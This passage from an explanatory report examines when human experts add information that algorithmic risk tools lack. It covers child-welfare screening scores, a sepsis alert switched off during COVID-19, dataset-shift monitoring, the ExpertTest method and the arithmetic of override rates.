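The workers still paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they screened in 77 per cent of the reports that should have been flagged based on their correct score, up from 65 per cent of similar reports before the launch. For all other reports, the share fell from 61 to 49 per cent. The rise is surprising because most of the flags were missing, but Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these reports still showed fairly high scores. They suggest that the tool may also have led workers to pay more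 attention to a family's history.

The last row of the table may reflect automation bias. Workers were more likely to investigate when a flag appeared by mistake, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. A worker who wanted to screen out such a report had to persuade a supervisor, which may have discouraged her even if she doubted the score. But with only 41 reports, the effect on workers' decisions did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

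### Access to the records or practised intuition?

The workers had two advantages over the tool. They could hear the caller, which gave them the kind of unrecorded information that Alur and colleagues model. They could also open the county's database and see the correct entry where the tool had received a zero. To catch that error, a worker needed a second source for the facts, like the nurse who can see that a recorded weight is wrong, but perhaps no special skill beyond knowing how to read a file.

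De-Arteaga and colleagues also considered this access a key reason for the result. They added that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they had practice interpreting the raw records. They wondered whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 call workers into 11 senior staff who had worked on the hotline before and after the launch, 16 junior staff who had started after it, and 49 temporary workers. They had both the displayed and the correct score for 14,475 reports. When the displayed score was too low, workers were 27 percentage points more likely to screen in the report than when the same displayed score was correct. Adjusting for the month, the supervisor and details of the report, such as the allegations and the ages of the people involved, reduced this difference to 12 points. Much of the apparent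 compensation for the fault therefore came from ordinary facts in the report. The remaining 12 points could reflect the family's history in the database, the caller's tone or something else the researchers could not observe.

Experience made no detectable difference. Among reports without a flag, the adjusted gap was about 14 points for senior staff, 15 for junior staff and 14 for temporary workers. If workers had relied on an intuition that takes years to develop, senior staff should have compensated better than people who worked there only occasionally. The similar results fit the simpler explanation that all three groups heard the calls and could open the same files.

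Senior workers screened in more reports than junior workers at every score and gave the score slightly less weight. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for senior staff and 1.1 for junior staff. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of actual maltreatment, so they could not determine whose decisions were better. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to more experienced workers, and the scores may not have captured that complexity.

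None of these workers knew that the tool was broken. They made thousands of decisions with wrong scores in front of them, and their judgment limited the damage, but each override corrected only one decision. A worker who saw a 9 and thought the family was at high risk could not tell whether the model had given the family's history little weight or had never received it, because the tool did not show its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but that workers might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

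### Correcting a tool that works as designed

Workers can also object to a pattern in the scores that isn't caused by a fault. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a summary of fieldwork in Allegheny County by one of the researchers, compares workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's decisions would have led to investigations of 68 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50 and 43 per cent respectively, which reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to 7.

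In July 2021 the researchers visited the workers and showed them these figures, which didn't surprise them. The workers thought the tool often scored a family too high because it had a long record with public agencies. A poor family on public benefits has more records in county data than a similar family with private insurance, and workers believed that Black families tended to have more such records. A few said they tried to reduce racial disparities. Most saw the smaller gap as a side effect of how they used old records. They read them to understand the family's present situation, so a prison sentence from ten years ago might count for little.

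This is local knowledge about how the county's data are produced, which a model trained on the data does not have. But the comparison is not quite fair to the tool, because using the tool alone would have led to more investigations of children in both groups. Fogliato and colleagues made a better comparison by holding the total number of investigations constant. The tool alone would have screened in 66 per cent of reports involving Black children and 51 per cent of the others, a gap of 15 points. Workers screened in 62 and 53 per cent, which still reduced the gap to 9 points. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently depending on the child's race, whereas in Kentucky judges' overrides of bail recommendations widened the racial gap.

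The fault complicates these figures because it was present throughout the period. Cheng and Chouldechova found that reports about white children were more likely to have inflated scores. At the same displayed score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child. This difference fell to 0.2 points once the researchers accounted for whether the displayed score was too high, too low or correct. Some of what looked like racial bias may therefore have been a response to risks that the faulty scores hid.

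A smaller gap between groups also does not show that workers chose the right families. They may have corrected overestimates or missed some children in danger. To tell which, researchers would need to know what happened to children in the families that nobody investigated.

### How caseworkers explain disagreement

The Allegheny data contain decisions but not the discussions behind them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a different tool. Like Allegheny's, it produces a score from 1 to 20. Its model predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years. It draws on 460 items, mostly about the family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits, and uses no information from the new report.

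Small teams of caseworkers read and discuss each report together and reach a preliminary decision. Teams with access to the tool then look at the score before making a final decision. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings, and a random subset of the reports went to teams that could see the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed a decision. Both times, the team had planned to screen out the report but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other).

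When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually explained why the tool had got it wrong. They pointed out that a family was already seeing a social worker, or that the child now stayed with a step-parent rather than the parent with the bad record. They knew which kinds of reporter they could usually trust and which local services might help. They also argued that the tool could not detect a recent divorce or a parent's decision to stop taking medication. These were often good points, since the model did not have the contents of the report.

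But Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team of caseworkers question a score that agreed with its decision. Some of the caseworkers' explanations for scores were also based on a misunderstanding of the tool. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only recorded history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Others admitted they had not read the training material.

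A model based on past records always lacks some of the present context, so caseworkers can cite missing context to reject almost any score. Meehl's warning about broken legs applies here, since a new step-parent may be a decisive fact or just a convenient excuse. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the families to see whether the team or the score had been right, so none of these disagreements is a proven corrective override. They also recorded the meetings soon after the tool was introduced, and caseworkers may use it differently now.

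### A hospital switches off its sepsis alert

Dataset shift can make a system unreliable across a whole site at once. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a case at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital used a widely adopted model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the model produced so many false alerts that the hospital switched it off.

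Before the pandemic, a fever was often a sign of a bacterial infection that could lead to sepsis. During the pandemic, many patients had a fever because of COVID-19, so a fever was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than it had been when the developers built the model. Andrew Wong and colleagues separately counted alerts from Epic's model at 24 American hospitals. They found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent after COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

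Finlayson and colleagues write that the hospital's AI governing committee, which one of them chairs, decided to switch off the model. They do not report who first noticed the problem. Elsewhere in the letter they advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgment, "as in the sepsis example above". This suggests that doctors or nurses on the wards had noticed the mismatch, but the letter doesn't describe how a complaint reached the committee or how long that took.

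The episode is therefore better evidence that a hospital can act on a mismatch than that intuition can reveal one. Staff could tell that a new disease was filling the wards without a subtle sense of their patients. But they had to connect that knowledge with the alerts on their screens, and someone needed the authority to turn the alerts off for everyone. A nurse who dismissed each false alert by herself would have protected her own patients from unnecessary treatment but left the problem in place, as the Allegheny workers did. Switching off the model also meant losing any correct alerts it would have produced.

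### A checklist for changed conditions

Finlayson and colleagues turned such experiences into a checklist of 14 questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour. For each question, they suggest what frontline clinicians should report and what a governing committee should monitor. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives more detail on the research behind each example. The table gives a selection.

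| What has changed? | Example | What clinicians can report |
|---|---|---|
| Software or equipment | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data software | New forms or devices, or a model that behaves differently after an update |
| The clinical setting | A system for diagnosing cataracts was over 98% accurate in a pilot and under 89% in a trial across several hospitals | Outputs that make less sense in the new setting |
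| Diseases | Google Flu Trends, which estimated levels of influenza, missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic | Recent events that may affect a model |
| Clinical practice | The specificity of a program for detecting melanoma differed by up to 40% depending on whether doctors had marked the skin with a surgical pen | Small changes in routine |
| Payment or coding rules | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold after American authorities changed the diagnostic codes and payment groups | Models that depend on diagnostic codes whose use may have changed |

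Clinicians are well placed to notice some of these changes. A clinician who marks skin with a surgical pen knows that her clinic has started doing so, while the software engineers may never hear of it. But she might not guess that a pen mark could cause a melanoma program to give a wrong result. The checklist is useful partly because it prompts her to report the change even if she has seen no wrong output.

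Other failures are almost impossible to notice from the ward. Researchers found that a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the make of the scanner and the date of the X-ray order. Its performance dropped significantly when they compared patients matched on such details. A doctor who sees one plausible result at a time would have little reason to suspect this. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend technical monitoring as well as reports from staff, and they want committees to tell clinicians what became of their reports. They do not present a trial of whether hospitals that use their checklist find problems sooner.

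### What automatic monitoring can catch

A program can watch for some kinds of dataset shift without help from clinicians. In a 2025 study, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues tested such a system on past records from seven Toronto hospitals, with a model that predicted which patients would die. The monitor compared data from new patients with older data and raised an alarm if they differed too much, so it could work before the new patients' outcomes were known. The researchers also found that retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic.

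Monitoring of this kind would probably have exposed the false zeros in Allegheny County. Fogliato and colleagues' sample averages about 150 reports a week. In an invented example, 40 per cent of families in the training data had an earlier report, but the faulty queries found one for only 20 per cent of new families. The expected count would be about 60 such families a week, and the actual count would be about 30. The weekly count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6, so the shortfall would be about five standard deviations, enough to trigger an alarm in the first week. Someone could then have looked up a few families in the database and found the missing records. The call workers had access to those records for two and a half years, but they saw one family at a time and had no reason to count zeros.

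An alarm that detects changes in a model's data can go off even when the model is still accurate. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, for example, its data will look different, but a model that already handles age well may remain accurate. A clinician or an engineer has to work out what has changed and whether to retrain the model, switch it off or leave it alone.

A monitor can also miss a harmful change if the inputs still look normal. Suppose that in an ordinary month a hospital has 100 patients with a fever, of whom 20 have bacterial sepsis. If a new virus raises the number with a fever to 200, the monitor will detect the increase. But if the hospital cancels planned operations at the same time, it may still have 100 patients with a fever, of whom only 5 have bacterial sepsis, and the model's inputs could look much the same. A monitor that compares predictions with final diagnoses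 could detect this change, but only after doctors had recorded enough diagnoses. A nurse who knows that most of her feverish patients have the virus could raise the problem on the first day.

Some changes don't show up in a system's inputs. After the rural clinic's only pharmacy closes, for example, patients arrive with the same ages, temperatures and complaints as before. The doctor could report the problem the morning the pharmacy closed, but an automatic monitor could detect it only after enough patients with low scores had become seriously ill.

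## How can we test whether an expert knows something the model does not?

When a doctor reports that the village pharmacy has closed, her colleagues can go and check. They can't check her reasons if she gives none, or if hundreds of doctors have made thousands of decisions without recording why. But hospitals usually have records of what their doctors decided, what the model received about each patient and what happened next, and researchers can use these to test whether the doctors used information missing from the model's inputs.

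### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

An expert can be less accurate than a system and still have information it lacks, as the table in the first section showed, so counting who is right more often is not enough to test for that information. In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues simulated a noisier version of that example, again with Y = X + U + ε. X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, U is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise ε has a variance of 1. The expert still counts X and U as plus or minus one each, but her estimate now includes separate random noise, also with a variance of 1.

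The system's average squared error is about 1.33, of which 1/3 comes from missing U (which has a variance of 1/3) and 1 from the noise in the outcome. The expert's is 2.67, of which 1/3 comes from treating X crudely, 1/3 from treating U crudely, 1 from the noise and 1 from her own inconsistency. Rescaling her estimates optimally reduces her error only to 1.92.

If she instead ignores U and changes nothing else, her average squared error is again 2.67, because ignoring U adds 1/3 to it, as much as her crude use of U did. Her accuracy is therefore the same whether or not her estimates contain information that no system confined to X could have.

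Beating the system would not prove that she has extra information either, since she may only be making better use of the recorded facts.

### ExpertTest, step by step

Alur and colleagues ask a different question. Among patients with the same recorded features, do those who worried the doctor fare worse than those who did not? If Ŷ stands for the expert's judgment, the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is

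Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that the outcome and the judgment are independent once X is known. The two may still be closely related across all patients, because a bad blood test both alarms the doctor and predicts a bad outcome. But if they are related even among patients with the same X, the judgment contains information that no function of X can supply, however sophisticated. Researchers therefore do not have to pick a particular model for the comparison.

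Their procedure, ExpertTest, has five steps:

1. Find pairs of past cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors in these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the expert's two judgments, and leave the features and outcomes where they are.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000, to make 1,000 artificial sets of judgments.
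5. Work out the share of artificial sets that contain fewer errors than the real one, using a further coin toss to settle each tie. This share is, for practical purposes, the p-value.

Suppose the doctor admitted one of two patients with identical records and sent the other home. If the null hypothesis is true, her choice was unrelated to their outcomes, and she was just as likely to have made the opposite one. Her real decisions are then like one more random shuffle and could rank anywhere among the artificial sets. If they match the outcomes better than nearly all of those sets do, she has been telling apart patients whose records are identical.

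Each run of the simulation had 1,000 cases, from which Alur and colleagues took 100 pairs matched on X. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the test detected the expert's extra information in 94 per cent of runs. When they also matched the pairs on U, the expert had no extra information, and the test wrongly detected some in 3 per cent of runs.

Researchers could use the same procedure to check whether nurses' worry only restates the vital signs.

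### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Doctors have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. To help them decide, they can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine facts: the patient's sex, two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or has fainted during this illness. Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score does not include blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

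The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. Adverse outcomes were urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42 per cent of patients had one. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the doctors or the rule admitted, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom they sent home.

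| Decision | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors admitted almost everyone who needed it, but also many people who turned out not to. A hospital manager who looked only at this table might replace their decisions with a cut-off of 2, which is considerably more accurate and almost as sensitive.

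The smallest run of ExpertTest used 100 pairs of patients, with both patients in each pair identical on all nine inputs. In 94 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions about the two patients does not change the number of errors, because the doctors made the same decision about both or both had the same outcome. In five of the other six, the doctors admitted the patient who later had an adverse outcome and sent home the one who did not, so a swap adds two errors. In the remaining pair they did the reverse, so a swap removes two.

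Six coin tosses can fall in 64 equally likely ways:

| Pairs swapped | Combinations | Errors compared with the real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair the doctors got wrong | 1 | Fewer |
| None of the six | 1 | Same |
| The pair they got wrong and one they got right | 5 | Same |
| Any other combination | 57 | More |

Of the 64 combinations, one beats the doctors and six tie with them. On average, half of the ties count against the doctors, which gives (1 + 3)/64, or 0.0625. Alur and colleagues reported 0.061 because they used 1,000 random shuffles instead of listing every combination. If every tie counted against the doctors, the result would be 7/64, or about 0.11, so 100 pairs are only weak evidence.

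The result is much clearer with 500 identical pairs. A swap would add errors in 21 pairs and remove them in 2. The reported p-value is below 0.001, which is the lowest result 1,000 shuffles can give. The same counting by hand gives a chance of about 1 in 56,000.

The doctors therefore had useful information that the nine inputs did not contain, even though a simple cut-off was more accurate than the doctors were. The test does not measure how many patients benefited from that information. In 477 of the 500 pairs, a swap made no difference, often because the doctors admitted nearly everyone.

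Some of the doctors' advantage might have come from the score simplifying its inputs. The score converts a blood test into a few points, so two patients with the same points can have different results, which the doctor sees. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the pairing with the original measurements. Among the 500 closest pairs, a swap would add errors in 23 and remove them in 3, so the simplification probably does not account for the whole advantage. However, no two patients matched exactly on these measurements, and the test is less reliable when paired patients differ.

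### When pairs do not match

Suppose one patient in a pair has slightly worse blood results than the other. The doctor may admit him for that reason alone, and a swap will then make her decisions look worse even if she knows nothing beyond the chart. Alur and colleagues proved a limit on how often such differences can mislead the test. For a chosen threshold α, L pairs and K shuffles, the probability of a false alarm is at most

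α + [1 − (1 − ε*)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

Here ε* is the gap, for the worst-matched pair, between one half and the true chance that the doctor's two judgments would fall one way round rather than the other. If the two cases in every pair are identical, ε* is zero and the middle term disappears. But if ε* is only 0.01 and there are 100 pairs, the middle term is 0.63 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

The real false alarm rate can be far below this limit, but it can also be very high. In another simulation, Alur and colleagues created 500 cases with three recorded features and an expert who had no extra information. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, in every run the test wrongly found that she had extra information. Using fewer pairs avoids bad matches but makes real knowledge harder to detect. In simulations where the recorded features were useless for prediction, the test with 25 pairs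 reliably detected an expert's knowledge only if she was right about 75 per cent of the time. With 150 pairs, 60 per cent was enough.

Good matches become harder to find as a model uses more features. With a nine-input score, many patients have identical inputs, but a model that processes a whole medical record or a scan may never receive the same input twice. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not extend naturally to such models.

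### Finding the cases where judgment helps

Even with nine inputs, too few patients have identical values to show which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) took 2,893 of the same emergency patients and grouped those with identical inputs. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of people, so doctors who seemed perceptive about one group might just have been lucky.

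Grouping patients by their total Glasgow-Blatchford score makes the groups bigger. The doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes at most score levels, including those just above and below 2. But this shows only that doctors add information to the score. They might not improve on a better formula that uses the same nine inputs.

The researchers therefore looked for groups that lie between these extremes. They call a group of cases S *algorithmically indistinguishable* if no model in a chosen class can tell its members apart in a way that helps to predict the outcome. Formally, every model *f* in the class has to satisfy

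|Cov(*f*(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where the covariance measures how far the model's output rises and falls with the outcome inside the group, and α is now a small tolerance. The patients in a group can have quite different records. For the emergency patients, the class consisted of all decision trees with up to three levels of questions. More than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics then collapsed into seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added information.

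Once the cases are in groups, the method fits a simple equation within each one to predict the outcome from the expert's judgment. Where her judgment is uninformative, the equation gives it no weight. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proved that within each group the equation's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

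4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

so the guaranteed gain grows with the strength of the link between the expert's judgment and the outcome.

In a test of the idea, eight models from a public competition and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the right answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the models did not differ significantly. But all eight models reported a collapse in 148 of the X-rays, or 29.6 per cent, and the radiologists could still tell some of these patients apart.

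| | Collapses correctly reported | Healthy lungs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model in this group. They measured performance with a correlation coefficient, which is zero for a model that gives everyone the same answer, however often that answer is right. The percentages in the table correspond to 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without. The models were therefore right for 106 of the 148 patients, radiologists 1 and 3 for 107 each, and radiologist 2 for 97. Letting a radiologist overrule the models would have added one correct answer with radiologist 1 or 3 and lost nine with radiologist 2.

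The radiologists' answers are more valuable for adjusting a probability. Before anyone asks radiologist 1, a patient in this group has a 72 per cent chance of a collapsed lung. If she reports a collapse, the chance rises to 79 per cent (89 of 113 patients), and if she reports none, it falls to 49 per cent (17 of 35). That could justify repeating the scan. These patients are also easy to identify before a radiologist looks at them, because the models all give the same answer.

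The five-radiologist vote is an imperfect standard because radiologists may share habits of reading X-rays that the models did not learn. Some of what looks like expert knowledge could just be agreement among radiologists.

### Missing from the data or missed by the model?

The three radiologists saw only the X-rays, as the models did, so a better model might learn whatever the radiologists added. The eight models came from a 2021 study, and newer ones may already detect some of it. The emergency doctors' advantage is different because it appeared among patients whose inputs were identical.

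Using a bigger class of models does not remove the problem. In a second experiment by Alur and colleagues, volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had solved it. The algorithm received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, and the researchers tuned it until no decision tree of up to five levels could improve on it substantially. It was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best set of volunteers. But among groups that the algorithm rated alike, the volunteers' guesses helped to predict which had succeeded. Perhaps they noticed facial expressions, which were not among the 33 features but which a model that analysed the whole photograph could have used.

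If doctors are using facts that the record lacks, a hospital can add those facts to the record or keep asking the doctors. If they are only reading the same data better than the current model does, their advantage may disappear with the next model. A finding that experts add information therefore applies only to a particular set of inputs and, unless the cases match exactly, to a particular class of models.

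### How much is the information worth?

A small p-value shows that an expert has some extra information, but that information may be too slight to matter. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a measure of its value, which they call agent-complementary information value. An agent can be a person, a model or a team. Let R(D) be the best average payoff that anyone could achieve by seeing only the agent's decisions D and knowing how such decisions have related to outcomes. The value of some further information V is the improvement from seeing both:

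ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

The table of four outcomes in the first section gives a simple example if the payoff is minus the squared error. The system's estimates alone give an average payoff of −1, and both sets together give 0, so the expert's estimates add 1 to the average payoff for someone who already has the system's. The expert's estimates alone, used as well as possible, give −2, so the system's estimates add 2 for someone who has only hers.

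The answer depends on the payoff. A hospital that considers a missed bleed ten times as bad as an unnecessary admission will value a doctor's warning differently from one that considers them equally bad. The measure also assumes that people use all the information perfectly, so it sets an upper limit on what they gain in practice.

Guo and colleagues tested whether this method could predict which of two models would help people more. They asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of 12 houses each in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with meaningless scales. One model used only the four facts that people could understand. The other used all six, with noise added to lower its accuracy to that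 of the first.

| | Model using all six facts | Model using four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the model | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| Value of the model's information to people (percentage points of error) | 4.61 | 2.00 |
| Actual reduction in people's error | 6.24 points | 5.96 points |
| Reduction when highlights showed where the model had information people lacked | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

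The two models were almost equally accurate, but the one with more information to add helped people slightly more. Its advantage was hard to see without the highlights. Across all versions of the display, the difference was 0.28 percentage points, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. An ordinary explanation of how each feature affected the prediction had no detectable benefit over showing the prediction alone. The researchers built the difference in information into the experiment, so the results don't show how often such differences arise in real work.

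The house experiment measured what a model adds to people. Guo and colleagues also measured what people add to models, using chest X-rays, radiologists' written reports and five image models. The outcome to be predicted was the result of blood tests for signs of heart trouble. The reports added information to every model's predictions, and every model added information to the reports. Because the outcome came from a laboratory, radiologists' shared habits cannot explain what the reports added, though they might in the atelectasis study. A report may also mention facts about the patient not visible in the image, so the added information could come partly from local knowledge and partly from skill at reading the image.

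Guo and colleagues also measured how much of the information value in the available evidence people's decisions captured, using data from an earlier 5,524-participant study of faked videos. A model's predictions captured about 65 per cent of that value, and people's unaided judgments about 15 per cent. When people could see the model's predictions, their decisions captured only 30 per cent.

### When the expert changes the outcome

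ExpertTest assumes that the expert's judgment does not affect what happens. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, but a nurse who expects a patient to deteriorate will try to prevent it. If she succeeds, her correct warning will appear in the data as a false alarm.

An expert's decision can also make her look better informed than she is. In the emergency study, an admitted patient could have an urgent procedure that a similar patient who was sent home would not have had. If the patient sent home recovered, or went to a hospital outside the system, the doctor would appear to have been right about both. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the admitting doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that they counted patients who later returned to the same hospital system. This makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

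In other settings, researchers see outcomes for only some of the cases. When Allegheny County's call workers screen out a report, nobody visits the family. If the workers screen in one of two families with identical records and screen out the other, researchers learn only what an investigator found in the first home. They cannot tell whether swapping the two decisions would have added or removed errors. Researchers who study judges have the same problem, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date.

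*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studies experts whose job is to change outcomes. Georgia State University used algorithmic alerts to identify students at risk and gave 520 of its 2016 entrants intensive advising as part of a randomised trial. These 520 students earned better grades than the comparison group and were more likely to graduate within six years. Of the eleven universities in the trial, only Georgia State showed significant benefits. The trial tested the alerts, degree plans and advisors as a package, so the results do not show how much the advisors' own judgment contributed.

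One advisor learned that a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, and helped design a timetable with classrooms close together. The student later earned high grades. Schechtman and colleagues would count this action as *expertly targeted* if it improved the student's outcome, if the advisor chose it because of information unavailable to the algorithm, and if it helped this student more than it would help a student without the medical condition.

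They proved that nobody can establish all this from records of features, actions and outcomes alone. Suppose 200 students have identical records. Advisors recommend a timetable to 100 of them, and 80 of those return the next term, compared with 60 of the other 100. The records would be the same whether the advisors found out who was struggling to find time for their classes and helped them stay, or students who already planned to return asked for a timetable and the advice made no difference.

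A weaker test is still possible. If advisors target their actions expertly, those actions should normally be related to later outcomes among students with similar records. Schechtman and colleagues checked for this with a modified ExpertTest, which swaps actions instead of predictions. They looked for links with bad outcomes as well as good ones, because advisors may give the most help to students in trouble. The data covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 types of action. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a statistically significant link to outcomes for five types of action.

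| Advisor's action | Students who received it were |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | more likely to average at least 3.5 that term |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | less likely to average at least 3.5 |
| Correcting a timetable | less likely to average at least 3.5 |
| Discussing problems with progress | less likely to average at least 3.5 |
| Recommending a timetable | more likely to return the next term |

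These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions that advisors recorded, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the actions were potentially expertly targeted. That figure is an upper bound because it counts every action of the five types, and many of them may have been routine. Two of the five results were also only just significant, and no action in a student's first year had a detectable link with graduating or still being enrolled after four years.

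Another weakness is that Schechtman and colleagues matched students on the term they were in and what the university knew when they enrolled, such as their school grades and family finances. They did not include grades from earlier terms at university. An advisor who discussed poor progress with a student may have been responding to last term's results, which an algorithm could easily have used. The advisors' written comments are better evidence of private knowledge because they describe personal circumstances, career plans and money troubles that guided the advice, though they do not show that the advice worked.

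### When is context worth having?

The tests above use data from experts at work. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) instead use theory to study how much a person should expect to gain from being able to explain his circumstances to a human. They begin with the broken leg, an example of an exceptional fact that a formula omits.

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a patient has some standard features, such as symptoms and test results, and many nonstandard ones, such as his finances or his sleep. An algorithm receives a large, fixed selection of the nonstandard features, the same for everyone. A doctor has time for only a few, but the conversation can turn to the ones that matter for this patient. They assume, in the doctor's favor, that the conversation always reveals the features that help the patient most. The value of context is how much the patient gains from this, compared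 with an evaluation based on the standard features alone.

The expected value of context provably shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. The proof assumes that the patient has no idea beforehand which nonstandard features matter, or in which direction, and that adding features does not make his condition more predictable overall. With many features, the link between them and illness can be so complicated that even the best possible small set of facts is unlikely to change the doctor's estimate much. A patient who wants an accurate evaluation should then prefer the algorithm. Under fairly mild conditions, 14 features are enough for this to hold if the doctor sees 10 per cent of them and the algorithm sees 90 per cent.

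The result is an average, so an occasional patient may still have a broken leg that changes the conclusion. The result can also fail when people know in advance that certain facts are important, or when so few facts matter that a patient can mention them all. The rural doctor, for example, already knows that a shared well can spread illness and can ask about it in one question. Iakovlev and Liang also assume that both the doctor and the algorithm draw the correct conclusion from what they see, and they leave out facts that only a human can obtain. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to hoping that a conversation will happen to turn up something important than to relying on a practitioner who has learned what to ask.

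## Why do many overrides make decisions worse?

A doctor who overrides a model when she has information it lacks can still do harm overall if she also overrides it when she has none. Meehl warned that people who are free to override a formula see "broken leg" exceptions far too often, and simple arithmetic shows how frequent overrides can be before they do more harm than good.

### The break-even rule

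Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer checks every answer, reversing a share *s* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one rescues a case and reversing a right one spoils it. Out of N cases, she rescues *s* × *e* × N and spoils *f* × (1 − *e*) × N. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her overrides help only when

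*f* < *s* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a practitioner corrects 40 per cent of its errors, she can reverse up to about 2.1 per cent of its correct answers before her overrides do more harm than good, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 50 errors and she corrects 20. If she also reverses 3 per cent of the 950 correct answers, she introduces about 28 errors, so the decisions are worse than they would have been without her overrides. She has agreed with the model about 95 per cent of the time and may well remember the 20 errors she corrected. But more than half of her overrides must be corrective to improve the decisions overall, and only about 41 per cent are.

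The next table keeps her habits the same (*s* = 40 per cent, *f* = 3 per cent) and changes the model.

| Model's error rate | Cases rescued per 1,000 | Cases spoiled per 1,000 | Net change | Highest *f* she can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 24 | +56 | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 27 | +13 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | −8.5 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 29.7 | −25.7 | 0.4% |

When a model is more accurate, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she might change to wrong ones. Her overrides improve on the model's results only if it is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. The call workers in Allegheny County had a much easier task, because the fault gave them wrong scores in more than three-quarters of reports.

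Her success at catching errors may also change as models improve. She may catch a larger share if the remaining errors come mostly from facts that only she can see, and a smaller share if they come from cases that everyone finds hard. But even if she caught every error of a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she would make decisions worse overall if she reversed more than about 1 per cent of its correct answers.

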